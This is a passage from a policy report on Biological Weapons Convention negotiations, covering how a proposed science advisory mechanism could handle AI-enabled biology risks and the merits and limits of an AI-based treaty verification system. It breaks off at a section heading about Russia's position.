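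The chair of the new group would then propose its members, taking account of consultations with the committee and the mechanism's officers, and the list would go through a second silence procedure. A single government could therefore stop a group on AI in April by objecting to the subject, or in May by objecting to a proposed member.

Members have used a silence procedure before. In May 2021, after the pandemic had repeatedly postponed their meetings, they used one to send several technical recommendations forward for formal approval, according to the report of the 2020 Meeting of States Parties. This is a fairly weak precedent for creating a group of experts by silence, because the 2021 decision only passed business on to later meetings, while creating the group would be a final decision.

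In February 2026, delegations disagreed about who should be able to create these groups. Some states worried that waiting for the five-yearly Review Conference would leave the mechanism unable to respond to events. Others asked who would decide on funding if a group were approved under a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless a state objects. France wanted the annual meeting or a silence procedure to approve specific topics, because a topic could be obsolete by the time the Review Conference adopted it.

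On 20 August, delegates agreed on the paragraph about creating temporary groups. According to CBW Events, they changed it to read that such groups "may be established for a specific time". This wording doesn't specify who would establish the groups, so that depends on the surrounding provisions and on how members settle the wider dispute over the annual meeting.

#### The 60-day rule

Once a temporary group existed, its chair would have to give members 60 days' notice of a meeting, up from 30 in the October draft. The Chair of the Working Group suggested allowing less notice in an emergency, but Russia wanted states parties to decide when that exception applied. Its delegate then asked what could count as an emergency for a purely scientific body, adding that in science "nothing can change in the space of just a month".

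That is a poor description of AI, as the Chair's August 2026 opening remarks about newly designed viruses show. The Russian delegate did have a point about the word "emergency", which members could have argued over for months. The United States proposed dropping the word and letting a group's members agree to meet sooner. Australia and Pakistan supported the proposal, and Russia accepted it.

This was one of the more useful changes to the draft, because 15 scientists can agree to an early meeting by email, while 189 governments may need weeks to get instructions. But it shortens only the wait for a meeting, and the group would still need states to approve it first.

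### A worrying result in March 2028

Suppose researchers announce on 1 March 2028 that an AI model has designed a toxin unlike any known one, and that the toxin works in laboratory tests. Assume also that the 2027 Review Conference created the mechanism early enough for both standing bodies to be ready, and chose a theme that covers AI.

The fastest route would use a temporary working group. The timetable below allows three months for the group's study and 30 days for each silence procedure, since the October draft does not set a length for these procedures.

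| Date | Step | Position on 27 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2028 | The Reporting Committee meets online and recommends a group | Online meetings agreed |
| 1 to 30 April | The mechanism's chair proposes the group, no state objects, and a donor supplies the money | Paragraph on creating groups agreed; how members give approval depends on the unresolved role of the annual meeting |
| 1 to 31 May | States approve the group's members by silence | Regional and gender balance in brackets |
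| 15 June | The group holds its first meeting, at short notice | Agreed |
| 15 September | The group adopts its report | Consensus rule unresolved |
| Late September | The secretariat posts the findings online | Treatment of temporary groups' reports disputed in February, with no settlement reported |
| December | The mechanism's chair presents the report to the annual meeting | The meeting's role unresolved |

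Governments could read the findings after almost seven months and discuss them formally after nine. If one member of the group refused a short-notice meeting, the first meeting could not take place until 31 July, and the report would be ready at the end of October, still in time for the December meeting. If the group's report had to go through the Review Group first, formal advice might be delayed until early 2029.

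If no temporary group is set up, the Reporting Committee could consider the result at its two meetings in 2028. This avoids both silence procedures and needs no donor. But the committee has six days of formal meetings a year for all its subjects, and perhaps only one or two members who know the field.

The slow route would begin in April 2028, when one government objects to the proposed group without giving a reason. If the theme also turned out not to cover AI, the annual meeting could perhaps approve an additional topic in December, but its power to do so is one of the questions the Chair set aside in August 2026. If the dispute over observers continued, the meeting might not be able to discuss the matter anyway.

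Members would then wait for the Review Conference in 2032, which would have to renew the mechanism's mandate and choose a theme that includes AI. States still dispute the words "by consensus" for both decisions. The Review Group could meet early in 2033 and the Reporting Committee later that year. Advice would reach states nearly six years after the original result, in December 2033, or in early 2034 if the committee's report had to wait for the Review Group's next session.

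Some advice might arrive sooner. The October draft requires the mechanism to prepare a broad study of science and technology for each Review Conference, and the experts could include the AI toxin in the 2032 study. The five-year compilation agreed in August 2026 would be less helpful, because the annual reports would not cover a subject the experts had never been permitted to study. If the 2032 conference failed to renew the mandate, no advice would follow.

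A single objection in April 2028 accounts for most of the difference between the two routes. As long as approval requires that no government objects, a timetable cannot remove the risk of an objection. A broad theme on AI would reduce that risk because the standing committee could begin work without a new decision.

### Must the experts agree?

The October draft would have each body adopt its reports by consensus, "including different and any minority views". If the experts disagreed about how much AI helps a trained biologist, they could record both opinions, but they would still have to agree on how to describe the disagreement. In a Review Group of nearly 200 people, one member could hold up the text.

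Cuba saw no difficulty in requiring consensus, since scientists regularly reach it. But scientists do so by accumulating evidence, usually over years, whereas a consensus rule in a committee gives each member a veto on the day of the vote. In February 2026 several delegations that wanted consensus reports accepted that a report could describe differing expert views. The Chair also acknowledged that a scientific judgement is not the same as a political one.

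A report on AI would often be more accurate if it recorded disagreement. Experts in 2026 could agree that a model had designed working bacteriophages but differ over what this implied for viruses that infect people. A government would learn more from a clear account of that difference than from a sentence vague enough for everyone to accept. But listing opposing views without showing how much support each had would make a lone dissenter look as important as 24 colleagues. The committee could avoid this by stating how many members held each view and what evidence they relied on, which the October draft permits but does not require.

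#### Facts or recommendations

Delegates have used the terms "factual report" and "substantive report" without defining them. CBW Events understood a factual report to be a short summary of the discussion and the differing views, while a substantive one would also contain conclusions and recommendations. Some delegates thought the draft required too many reports of every kind.

A factual summary would be easier to adopt than a recommendation and might reach governments sooner. A foreign ministry would learn, for example, that an AI model had designed a toxin and that experts disagreed about the danger, but an official without scientific training might not know what to do with this. A recommendation, for instance that members check whether their DNA-screening rules cover the new design, would give the official a task. However, other governments could oppose it, especially if they expected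 it to lead to export restrictions.

The October draft favours letting the mechanism make recommendations. The mechanism would advise on developments that could pose significant risks or bring significant benefits, and on how countries govern them. That mandate would let the experts discuss safeguards for AI models as well as what the models can do. The mechanism would have no decision-making power, so governments could ignore recommendations they disliked. This makes it somewhat easier to defend substantive reports against the charge that scientists are taking over policy.

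### Independence and conflicts of interest

Delegates agree that the experts should serve in their own capacity but disagree on how to protect that independence. They spent much of the afternoon of 18 August 2026 discussing a paragraph that says each committee or working group member "should" declare any activity that could affect their impartiality.

The Chair asked what would happen if an expert lied, and whether the others should blame the expert or the government that had nominated them. Russia used that uncertainty to argue against the paragraph. Its delegate said that Russia had no such practice at home, that groundless accusations could block experts' work, and that a state's nomination was already the best guarantee of trust. Canada answered that scientists declare conflicts of interest all the time, usually without punishment. The United States added that the most experienced people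 often have conflicts, and that governments should know about them when they weigh the advice.

This last argument applies strongly to AI. Many experts on the most advanced models work for the companies that build them, own shares in those companies or depend on them for access to the models. Excluding all of these people would leave the mechanism's experts less informed, but readers can't judge what they write without knowing about their connections. Nomination by a government doesn't solve the problem, because the government may share the expert's interest in a national company.

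France wanted the text to require experts to declare their interests before appointment, and Peru wanted the duty to continue throughout their term. India suggested a voluntary declaration in good faith, so that nobody could disqualify an expert for not submitting one. The United Kingdom raised the possibility of reviewing the membership of anyone who submitted an inaccurate declaration. The Chair sent the issue to a small group, and CBW Events recorded no agreement by the end of the session.

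The October draft had been stricter, requiring experts to disclose conflicts of interest to the mechanism's chair, who could ask them to stand aside from the subject concerned. The chair and vice-chairs could also suspend or dismiss a member who broke the code of conduct. Germany told the August meeting that delegates had deleted earlier language on consequences. Even without penalties, a declaration would be worth keeping, because an incomplete one can damage an expert's reputation, future roles and funding, according to Guthrie, who has made such declarations for advisory committees.

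### Regional and gender balance

Most delegations that spoke in August wanted the mechanism's membership to reflect regional and gender balance. Niger objected to the phrase "with due reflection of" equitable geographical distribution because it described an effort rather than a result, and proposed "reflecting equitable geographical representation" instead. Many others agreed. Iran supported the change but preferred "equal opportunity" for men and women over "gender balance".

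Delegates left the paragraph unresolved. The United States did not want any of the bracketed language and did not join a consensus. On 21 August Pakistan presented a compromise, but Spain said the compromise's wording on gender weakened what Spain had already conceded. According to the United Nations transcript, Uganda's delegate said he would be shocked if people met to discuss outbreaks that affected his country without Uganda being represented.

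Regional balance affects the content of advice on AI as well as its fairness. An expert from a country with many outbreaks may see more value in a model that identifies pathogens, and more harm in a filter that blocks questions about them. A committee drawn mainly from countries with large AI companies might overlook this, and countries that import AI models might distrust its advice on access to them. But the committee's 25 seats must also cover microbiology, medicine, production methods and much else. If governments nominate AI specialists only from the few countries that build the leading models, the committee may have to choose between expertise and balance when it fills an AI seat.

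### The chemical weapons board

These matters are simpler under the Chemical Weapons Convention because its organisation has a Director-General. Article VIII requires the Director-General to set up a Scientific Advisory Board and appoint its members in consultation with states parties. The Director-General can also create a temporary working group on a particular issue after consulting the board, without a silence procedure among governments. The board has used such a group to study AI, and the group completed its final report in 2026, while BWC members were still negotiating how to create one.

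The BWC has no official with powers comparable to the Director-General's, so the drafters had to divide that role among the mechanism's chair, the Review Conference and the members, whose silence counts as consent. This explains much of the draft's complexity. Without such an official, copying the chemical board's rules would not make the BWC mechanism as quick.

Delegates looked to the chemical treaty's board for ideas about conflicts of interest. Panama pointed to a rule under which a member with a conflict can be asked to withdraw from the activity concerned. Poland's delegate, who had experience of the treaty, said the board had worked well for years and knew of no state abusing the rule to attack a member's impartiality. India was more cautious and cited concerns that such questions could become political there. Neither delegation described a particular case, but Poland's account weakens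 Russia's claim that declarations would invite groundless accusations.

The chemical board reports to the Director-General, who can use its findings in the organisation's own work and advise member states. The BWC mechanism would instead report to governments, which would each have to find someone in their own country able to act on a study of AI. However, every BWC member could put an expert in the Review Group, whereas most members of the chemical treaty have nobody on its board at any given time. Governments that distrust foreign experts may take advice more seriously if their own scientist helped discuss it.

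## The proposal to verify the treaty with AI

On 23 September 2025, while the Working Group was negotiating how scientists might advise governments about AI, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He also called on every nation to help end the development of biological weapons. The National's *Trump lambasts friend and foe alike in UN address* (2025) reported that he had pledged to pioneer the system in coordination with world leaders.

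The announcement surprised people who follow the treaty, because Washington had rejected the verification protocol in 2001 and had been wary of the subject ever since. In a statement to BWC members, the United States (2021) had argued that a legally binding regime would not effectively assure compliance. It said any agreed measures would have to give reasonable confidence that other states were obeying Article I and Article II, which requires members to give up any biological weapons they already hold. An AI system would have to meet the same standard.

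### From a speech to a side event

Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a January 2026 blog post on The Trench by a writer with 29 years' experience of BWC meetings. Trump linked the proposal to the unproven claim that "reckless experiments overseas" had caused the COVID-19 pandemic. He said he hoped the UN would play a constructive role, but did not explain what the system would examine or who would run it. Neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan.

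The treaty then featured in many speeches in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. In one speech from outside government, *Statement on Biological Weapons*, Lentzos (2025), a researcher at King's College London, welcomed the new attention to verification, including approaches based on AI, as a chance to modernise the treaty. Lentzos added that states had a responsibility to pursue it in a way that reinforced confidence and cooperation.

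US diplomats briefed several governments on the idea in Geneva a few days before the Working Group met in December 2025, but they did not submit a working paper on it. One person who attended thought the initiative could keep people busy for a couple of years but lacked any concrete vision.

The fullest official account came at the US side event of 15 December. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, spoke alongside officials from the departments of War, Energy, and Health and Human Services. Visits at his level are rare, and The Trench could recall only three others in 29 years. DiNanno suggested that AI could:

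- help governments compile their confidence-building returns
- flag potentially problematic research
- monitor supply chains
- detect an attack early and help trace its source
- improve the screening of DNA orders

Governments could do most of these things at home, without a system shared by 189 countries. In his last paragraph, DiNanno called for "new thinking" on verification but did not mention AI. When a member of a non-governmental organisation asked how anyone could prepare AI for verification, make sure it worked and keep people's confidence in it, the speakers avoided the questions.

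The Trench concluded that Trump had no concrete system in mind. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged the treaty's members to spend less time analysing the details and to use the political opening. Both may be right, because a speech with no plan behind it can still make it easier for American diplomats to discuss verification, which they had been reluctant to do for most of the previous 25 years.

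Other governments said little in public. On 27 November 2025 China published a policy paper that again called for a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism, according to CBW Events. The paper shows how far apart the starting positions of China and the United States were, although it was not a reply to Trump.

The initiative seems to have made little progress since. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a SIPRI study published in March (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley 2026), found that AI-enabled verification had not gone beyond exploratory discussion at the BWC. The daily reports on the Working Group's February and August sessions record no US proposal for the system.

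### How such a system might work

Without an official design, analysts have sketched their own. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* describes a system that would mostly work off-site, meaning that nobody would have to enter a laboratory. It might run as follows:

1. The system collects members' confidence-building returns along with public laws, budgets, purchasing notices, patents, scientific papers and health reports. It could add trade records and satellite images.
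2. A language model converts this material into a form that analysts can compare. The returns alone include scanned forms, electronic templates and long written annexes, in several languages.
3. Other software looks for gaps, contradictions and sudden changes, such as a sharp rise in purchases of equipment for work on highly infectious organisms.
4. Human analysts examine each alert and discard those with an obvious innocent explanation.
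5. If a question remains, the country concerned receives the reasons for the alert and has time to reply in writing. Other members can then ask for consultations under Article V.

Laboratory records would reveal more than public documents. Smith and colleagues explain that many laboratories already use software that logs who enters, which samples they take out and how much material they use. A model could learn the normal pattern and pick out unusual withdrawals, or supplies that do not match an approved experiment. Drug manufacturers already use AI in a similar way to spot faults in production. But Smith and colleagues intend this for laboratories to check themselves and for national regulators to decide where to look. Few governments are likely to give such detailed records to an international body.

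To analyse trade data, the software has to recognise which goods are sensitive. Smith and colleagues report that publicly available AI assistants often misclassified products when given a technical description and the relevant export rules. The models struggled with the layers of conditions and exceptions in those rules. Newer models may do better, but a correct classification would show only that a product needs a licence, not what the buyer planned to do with it.

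### Purpose and hidden work

A vaccine institute might stop publishing papers on a dangerous bacterium and, in the same year, buy much larger fermentation tanks. The system could detect both changes. But the institute might be working on a weapons programme, or it might be preparing to manufacture a vaccine and keeping its results secret until it had a patent. Under the general purpose criterion, the tanks would be illegal in the first case and legal in the second, so an investigator would need to know why the institute bought them.

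More data would not necessarily solve this. Peaceful and prohibited research often look the same, as Smith and colleagues point out, so an algorithm's finding would be weak evidence of a violation. Inspectors also cannot rely on measuring quantities, as they can with nuclear material or chemicals. Living organisms reproduce and die, so the amount entering a building is a poor guide to the amount inside, according to CBW Events.

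A lack of alerts would prove even less, because a government could keep a programme out of its returns, budgets and journals, leaving the system little to analyse. AI might also help the government hide the programme. DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025) warn in *Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis published by the US National Defense University, that someone who can model what a surveillance system detects can also plan work to stay below its threshold. An attacker could also use AI to generate false public health records that disguise the origin of an outbreak.

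AI would be more reliable at finding plain contradictions. If a country's return listed one high-security laboratory while its budget paid for two, an analyst could ask about the second without guessing at anyone's motives. The mismatch might well be a clerical mistake, such as an official using last year's form. Finding such errors would improve the returns, but it would fall well short of the enforcement that Trump promised.

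### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate detector would raise many more false alarms than correct ones, because violations are presumably rare. The following figures are illustrative, not estimates of how many violations exist.

Suppose the system monitors 10,000 biological facilities, of which five secretly work on weapons. It correctly flags 99% of the violators and wrongly flags only 1% of the innocent facilities. It would then raise about five real alarms (99% of 5) and about 100 false ones (1% of 9,995). The chance that any given alarm is real is:

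4.95 ÷ (4.95 + 99.95) = 4.7%

About 20 of every 21 alarms would point to an innocent laboratory. This share depends on the assumptions, but the number of violators and the false-alarm rate affect it far more than a small improvement in catching violators would.

| Violators among 10,000 facilities | Innocent facilities wrongly flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
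| 5 | 1% | 5 | 100 | 4.7% |
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 5 | 5% | 5 | 500 | 1% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 5 | 10 | 33% |

The detector would still be useful in the first case. A facility chosen at random has a 0.05% chance of being a violator, and an alarm raises that almost a hundredfold, to 4.7%, which gives analysts a much shorter list of facilities to examine. But 4.7% is far too low to justify accusing a government of breaking the treaty, and far short of the "high degree of confidence" that the United States once said a compliance judgement requires.

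A second check could help a great deal if it were equally accurate and completely independent of the first. About five real alarms and one false one would then remain, so roughly 83% of the remaining alarms would be real. But independence would be difficult to achieve, because analysts who reread the same papers and purchasing records would tend to repeat the software's mistakes. To learn something new, they would probably need a candid reply from the government or a visit to the site, and BWC members have no agreed system of visits.

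The detector's accuracy would also be hard to measure. Developers usually test such software on many known examples of what it should find, but there are few confirmed biological weapons programmes, and a modern programme would leave different traces from the older ones. A developer could honestly report 99% accuracy on invented cases and still know little about how the system would perform on real ones.

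### Whose data, and whose system?

The countries that publish the most would probably face the most false alarms. Of the 113 states that had submitted confidence-building returns when the secretariat wrote its 2025 report, 74 restricted access to them, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review. A system that used only public returns could closely examine 39 of the treaty's 189 members but would have much less information about the rest.

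Comparing one year with the next would also be difficult. Smith and colleagues cite secretariat figures showing that only 60 members filed a return every year from 2020, while 35 had never filed one by mid-2025. They attribute poor reporting more to a lack of staff and administrative capacity than to political resistance. A missing return is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing, and software that treated it as suspicious would often penalise small ministries for lacking staff.

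Using the returns to look for violations could also discourage countries from filing them. According to CBW Events, delegates stressed in August 2025 that the returns can promote compliance but are not designed to assess it. Members disagree about whether they are obliged to submit returns, so a government that expected an algorithm to search its return for contradictions might disclose less or stop filing.

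Secrecy is another problem. CBW Events asked whether a shared system might learn from classified national information and then leak it, but without that information the system would miss much of what intelligence agencies know. Smith and colleagues point to methods from other fields that let organisations compare encrypted data without fully revealing them. They also discuss distributed ledgers, which are shared records that make later changes to a document easy to detect. A ledger could show whether a country's return had been altered after filing, but not whether it was true.

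Governments would also want to know how the system reached its conclusions. DiEuliis and colleagues expect some governments to resist AI-based verification because they fear espionage, loss of control over their data or an algorithm they cannot inspect. They also warn that a state could use fabricated evidence to accuse a rival. BWC members had already faced disputed accusations in 2022, when Russia made claims about Ukraine.

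The remedies in that analysis include results that people can interpret, common standards for measuring performance, and exercises in which one team tries to deceive the system, all of which would help. A proposal to combine public health and defence intelligence networks is riskier. It might make manipulation easier to spot, but health ministries might share less information about outbreaks if they thought it was going to foreign intelligence services.

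Two of the same authors were more hopeful in a later article, *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Annett, Giordano and Melley, 2026), which called Trump's proposal a significant milestone. But it argued that enforcement would need purpose-built systems that outsiders could audit, and that AI could not replace human judgement in such serious decisions. It also said the system's legitimacy would depend on cooperation among many countries and on international standards.

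The choice of operator remains open. Georgetown Security Studies Review notes that some governments would object to a system controlled by the United States or a single company. The treaty's secretariat would be more acceptable, but it has only a handful of staff and no authority to judge compliance. Smith and colleagues add that many developing countries lack the computing power and expertise to run such tools. Such a country could receive an AI-generated query about its laboratories and be unable to check the analysis behind it. Treating computing power as assistance under Article X, as Nelson suggests, would reduce this imbalance.

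Smith and colleagues see more immediate value in more modest uses. A government could use a language model to assemble its return from the records of several ministries and find inconsistencies before submitting it. An official would still check the result. This would need no agreement in Geneva, and the country would keep control of its data. It might also give any future verification system better data.

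### Trying it on an invented violation

In November 2025, Cassidy Nelson proposed a "digital verification exercise" that would test the idea on a simulated violation before anyone relied on it. Her short text, published by UNIDIR, does not discuss the risks of such an exercise, and many of the problems above would affect it too.

The great advantage of an invented case is that the organisers know the answer. They could create records for several hundred imaginary facilities, hide two or three violations among them, and count how many violations the system found and how many innocent facilities it flagged. The records would need to include missing returns, badly translated documents and deliberate deception, because a high score on unrealistically tidy records would mean very little.

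An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes a one-year voluntary pilot with real returns and public data. The secretariat would make small changes to the forms and its website so computers could read the information more easily, and countries would have a clear way to respond to alerts. The organisers would judge the pilot by whether returns became more complete, how many countries took part, how many clarifying exchanges followed, and whether users found the process fair.

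Those are sensible measures of whether members find the system useful, but they would not show whether it can detect violations. Many of the clarifying exchanges, for example, might be the result of false alarms. The pilot would publish summaries for policymakers but not the code or models, which would protect sensitive details but give sceptical governments less reason to trust the results. It would make sense to run the simulated exercise first and use real countries' data only if the error rate was tolerable.

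### The planned working group on verification

The obvious place to discuss these ideas would be a new working group on compliance and verification, which the 2027 Review Conference could create. The group would be "open-ended", meaning that any member may take part. According to CBW Events, there was clear consensus by February 2026 that the conference should set it up. As of 27 August 2026, it was still only a proposal in the existing Working Group's draft report.

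Under the mandate in the Chair's rolling text of July 2025, the group would study specific ways to check whether members obey the treaty, among them "possible legally-binding measures". The aim would be to make members more confident in one another, and to catch and discourage violations. The group would consider the measures' political, technical, legal, staffing and financial aspects. The mandate does not mention AI but is broad enough to cover it.

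It would also give members their first chance in decades to study the technical questions properly. Government experts last did so in VEREX, a process that identified 21 possible verification measures in 1993. Revill (2024) noted in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance* that open-source information and microbial forensics, the study of microbes as evidence, may offer options that were unavailable in the late 1990s. He also saw a gap between what is technically possible and what members think of it.

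Many delegations supported a plan for the group to meet for 20 days a year. The secretariat initially estimated the cost at about US$600,000 a year, roughly 30% of the treaty's current budget, without any extra staff. That would pay only for talks about verification, so AI may appeal to finance ministries as a cheaper alternative to inspectors. But the visits needed to check the AI's alarms could cost much more than the software.

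#### Binding or voluntary

Delegates have argued most about the words "possible legally-binding measures". Members chose that phrase in 2022 to leave open whether the measures would be binding. When it came up again in February 2026, some delegations said that no effective verification system can be voluntary. Others accepted that the core should be binding but wanted to explore additional non-binding measures. Bastiaan Blaauw of the Netherlands consulted delegations during a break and concluded that the Chair's original paragraph was still the best basis for further work.

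An AI system could be used under a voluntary arrangement or a binding agreement. A voluntary arrangement could start sooner, but the countries that most needed watching could stay out. Under a binding agreement, members could be required to supply agreed data and answer questions, which would make the analysis easier and the findings harder to ignore. They would also have to agree in advance what would count as an alarm, who could see it and how a country could contest it.

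The United States wanted the new group to concentrate on Articles I and II, in line with its earlier standard for verification. Many delegations objected. Some pointed out that other articles also contain prohibitions. Others wanted to include Article X, so that members would also check whether countries were sharing technology as promised. In principle, AI could help with this by tracking refused export licences, if governments disclosed them, but the countries most eager to use AI to look for weapons might be less eager to use it this way.

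#### Unease about open sources

In August 2025, delegates agreed more on how verification should begin than on what should happen next. Countries would first send declarations to an international body, which would evaluate them. CBW Events noted that the delegates who were uneasy about "open sources" did not distinguish between the different kinds.

The distinction matters for AI because an off-site system would depend heavily on open sources. A law in a government's official gazette is an open source, and so is an anonymous post on social media. Commercial satellite images fall in between, because they may be accurate but only some countries can afford to buy and interpret them. Delegates could agree on a list of acceptable sources, starting with documents that governments publish. This would exclude some useful evidence but make it harder to plant false information in the system.

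If the 2027 conference creates the group, members would probably consider its results at the following Review Conference, in 2032, and any negotiation of a binding agreement would come after that. Interested governments could test software on imaginary laboratories much earlier, because a digital exercise of this kind does not require consensus.

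## Why agreement has been slow

The BWC as a whole can act on AI only if all 189 members consent. Before an international panel could study an AI model for them, they would have to agree on the science advisory mechanism, the cooperation mechanism and the rest of the Working Group's report, and then on a decision by a Review Conference. In the daily reports on the negotiations, no delegation holds up these agreements because of AI. The delays come from disputes over sanctions, aid money and the powers of meetings, some of them decades old.

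### Why science advice depends on aid

CBW Events noted in August 2025 that the science and cooperation mechanisms had become so closely linked politically that members were unlikely to adopt either one alone. The two would do separate jobs, and no rule obliges members to create both. Under the bargain behind Article X, members give up biological weapons and accept controls on hostile uses of biology, and in return those controls should not hinder peaceful work. A promise to do more for Article X was key to the 2022 consensus. Countries that mainly want help with laboratories and disease control have little reason to approve the science mechanism first and hope that the cooperation mechanism will follow.

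Because of the pairing, delegates reordered paragraphs of the draft in August 2026 so that the decisions on the two mechanisms would mirror each other.

Linking the science body to the cooperation mechanism probably helps science advice, because it gives governments with little interest in a science panel a reason to accept one. But it also means the text on science can't be settled until the text on aid is. By August 2025 most delegates who stated a preference were happy with the basic design of the science body. They disagreed more about how the cooperation mechanism would raise and spend money.

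| Question | Arguments for | Arguments against | Late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should compulsory contributions pay for the cooperation fund? | The income would be predictable, and every member would have a stake | Voluntary gifts are more flexible, and poor countries would not pay towards their own aid | The draft relied on voluntary gifts |
| Should a country that receives help pay part of the cost? | It would feel responsible for the project and keep it going | Even a small charge could keep some countries out | Delegates had adopted a paragraph in February |
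| May donors outside the treaty, such as the European Union, contribute? | The fund would have more sources of money | The United States objected but did not make its concerns clear | Unresolved |
| May large donors observe the small group that steers the mechanism? | Donors would trust the fund more | Donors would gain too much influence | Unresolved |

Some of these differences come from national accounting rules. In December 2025 Canada and Sweden said their capitals had instructed them to support only a voluntary fund. South Africa said its financial regulations made voluntary contributions difficult, although it could pay a compulsory one.

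A compromise on one question could also make another harder. India pointed out in August 2026 that the fund had begun as compulsory and become voluntary in the search for consensus. Once the fund depended on donations, the choice of donors mattered much more. The Netherlands said it would probably not contribute if the EU could not, according to CBW Events. India wanted members to weigh the need for donors against the need for care about where the money came from.

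Guthrie suggested judging the mechanism's success by whether it attracts money that donors would not have given anyway, and he found it striking how rarely delegates discussed this. If the mechanism only redirected existing aid, the years of delay to science advice would have achieved very little.

### The plan that Russia halted

In 2024 supporters of the two mechanisms tried to get them adopted ahead of the slower topics. They wanted a Special Conference in 2025 to create both, and on 8 December 2024 the Chair issued a draft decision for it.

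Those who wanted early agreement on the mechanisms had a reasonable case. The 2022 conference had said that it "decides to develop" them, and some delegations later argued that this settled the matter in principle. The seven topics had a weaker status, because the conference had only asked the group to examine them and develop measures. Some delegates also thought that agreeing on the mechanisms early would leave more time to prepare the work on verification.

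On the evening of 12 December, the second-to-last day of the session, Russia interpreted the group's mandate in a way that the plan's supporters did not share. A Special Conference would have needed consensus to reach an outcome, so the plan went no further. Because of the disruption, delegates did not try to adopt a procedural report, the short record of attendance and documents that is normally a formality.

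Thirty-nine countries, including the United States, replied with a working paper that set out their own reading of the mandate. Most were European states or US allies, and none were from Africa or Latin America. Countries in those regions did not necessarily agree with Russia, and CBW Events reported wide support for continuing. Still, a more varied list of sponsors would have made the paper harder to dismiss as the view of one bloc.

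Iran said in August 2025 that the group should treat all elements of its mandate equally. If the elements were agreed separately, a state that wants binding verification could lose bargaining power once others had the mechanisms they wanted. This argument for keeping the elements together weakened once the draft included a new working group on verification. CBW Events thought it would be odd if states that had once blocked other work because verification was missing now blocked a package that included it.

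If the Special Conference had gone ahead and succeeded, the science body might have started work in 2026. That chance had probably passed by the end of August 2025, because a later conference would have been too close to the 2027 Review Conference to save much time.

### The missed deadline

The members had hoped to finish in 2025, which marked 50 years since the BWC entered into force and a century since the Geneva Protocol, the treaty that bans the use of biological weapons. The session of 8 to 12 December was their last chance to do so. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, warned that failure would probably delay the recommendations "until 2028 at the earliest".

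The Chair stopped delegations from making general speeches and took them through his 29-page draft paragraph by paragraph. By Tuesday night the group had reached page 8, though the first three pages were mostly factual. On Wednesday it covered about another page and a half in six hours. When the session closed on Friday, delegates had just started page 21.

Delegates spent much of the time debating whether to write that members "can", "may", "must" or "should" do things. Western European delegations thought "encourage" already made an activity optional, while Russia wanted the text to separate voluntary actions clearly from obligations.

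At Canada's suggestion, the Chair began to drop any amendment that only one delegation supported. "Consensus here is not a veto", he said. The practice reduced the number of paragraphs that delegates had to set aside, but a state could still reject the whole report at the end.

The group also lacked a strong reason to hurry. A Review Conference can start planning as soon as it agrees on something, but the Working Group's text must go to a later conference, where delegates will probably renegotiate it. CBW Events thought this had allowed some loss of focus. Delegates did not seem to agree on whether the report should describe the state of policy or set out decisions on what to do next.

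The annual Meeting of States Parties was then due to last three days, according to the *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), but the dispute over observers ended it on the first day. The Working Group's failure to agree on a report had made this more likely, because an agreed report would have put pressure on members to hold a proper meeting and take the report forward.

The Chair used the spare rooms and interpreters for more talks on the draft. Belgium objected that its experts had already gone home. The Chair suggested that they follow by webcast, but Russia blocked the webcast because the talks were informal.

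### From half the text to 93.5%

Members created an extra session in February 2026 by moving five days from the August session, which gave the talks momentum but added no meeting time. The Chair limited a first comment on any paragraph to three minutes and a second to two. He also gave difficult passages to small groups, with some success. Husham Ahmed of Pakistan worked with delegates on four linked paragraphs about offers of help and the databases that list them. He said the result left everyone "equally unhappy", and the meeting adopted all four paragraphs as a package.

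Officials measured progress by the share of the draft in green (agreed formally) or yellow (agreed only in informal talks).

| Date | Share of the draft | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | About half | Green |
| 9 February 2026 | About 60% | Green and yellow |
| 11 February 2026 | About 70% | Green |
| 13 February 2026 | 75% | Green and yellow |
| 18 August 2026 | 90.6% | Green |
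| End of the August session | 93.5% | Green and yellow |

The 75% and 93.5% figures are directly comparable. The earlier rise, from about half to 75%, looks larger than it was because only the later figure includes yellow text. The last two rows show that green text grew by at most about three percentage points after 18 August.

These figures measure the amount of text, not its importance. The two words "by consensus", for example, could determine whether one state can stop the science body from taking up AI. According to CBW Events, the Chair warned in February that the uncoloured quarter "may be the most difficult parts" and that much of it reflected political choices.

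Even green paragraphs are agreed only "ad referendum", meaning provisionally, until members accept the whole document. A government that approved the paragraph on temporary scientific groups in August could reject it in December because it disliked the text on the aid fund. The practice lets negotiators concede one point before they know what they will get on another. It also means that a draft with 93.5% of its text agreed still has no force.

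Informal agreement, marked in yellow, was even weaker. On 17 August the Chair expected to turn the yellow paragraphs green without much trouble, but a delegation objected to the first one. More objections followed, and he asked why governments sent people to informal talks if they would not accept the results. A crowded small-group meeting that afternoon achieved little. The Chair ended the day early and told delegates to go home and think about whether they wanted "to be serious".

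Two days later he called a gain of 2% since Monday "unacceptable", according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *5th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*. He sorted the open paragraphs into seven clusters and sent five of them to small groups. Those five covered sanctions, confidence-building measures, verification, the aid fund and science. By Friday delegates had settled the section on confidence-building measures and almost all the disputed points on what the verification group would discuss. The group on the aid fund had nothing specific to report that day.

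The Chair set aside the other two clusters, on consensus and on the powers of the annual meeting. Both affect how the science mechanism could take up AI.

### What the objecting states want

Before the August session, CBW Events wrote that two delegations, Iran and Russia, had raised objections at recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly supported the draft. Ministers from the two countries had met a week earlier and agreed to cooperate more fully in several forums, including the BWC.

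#### Russia

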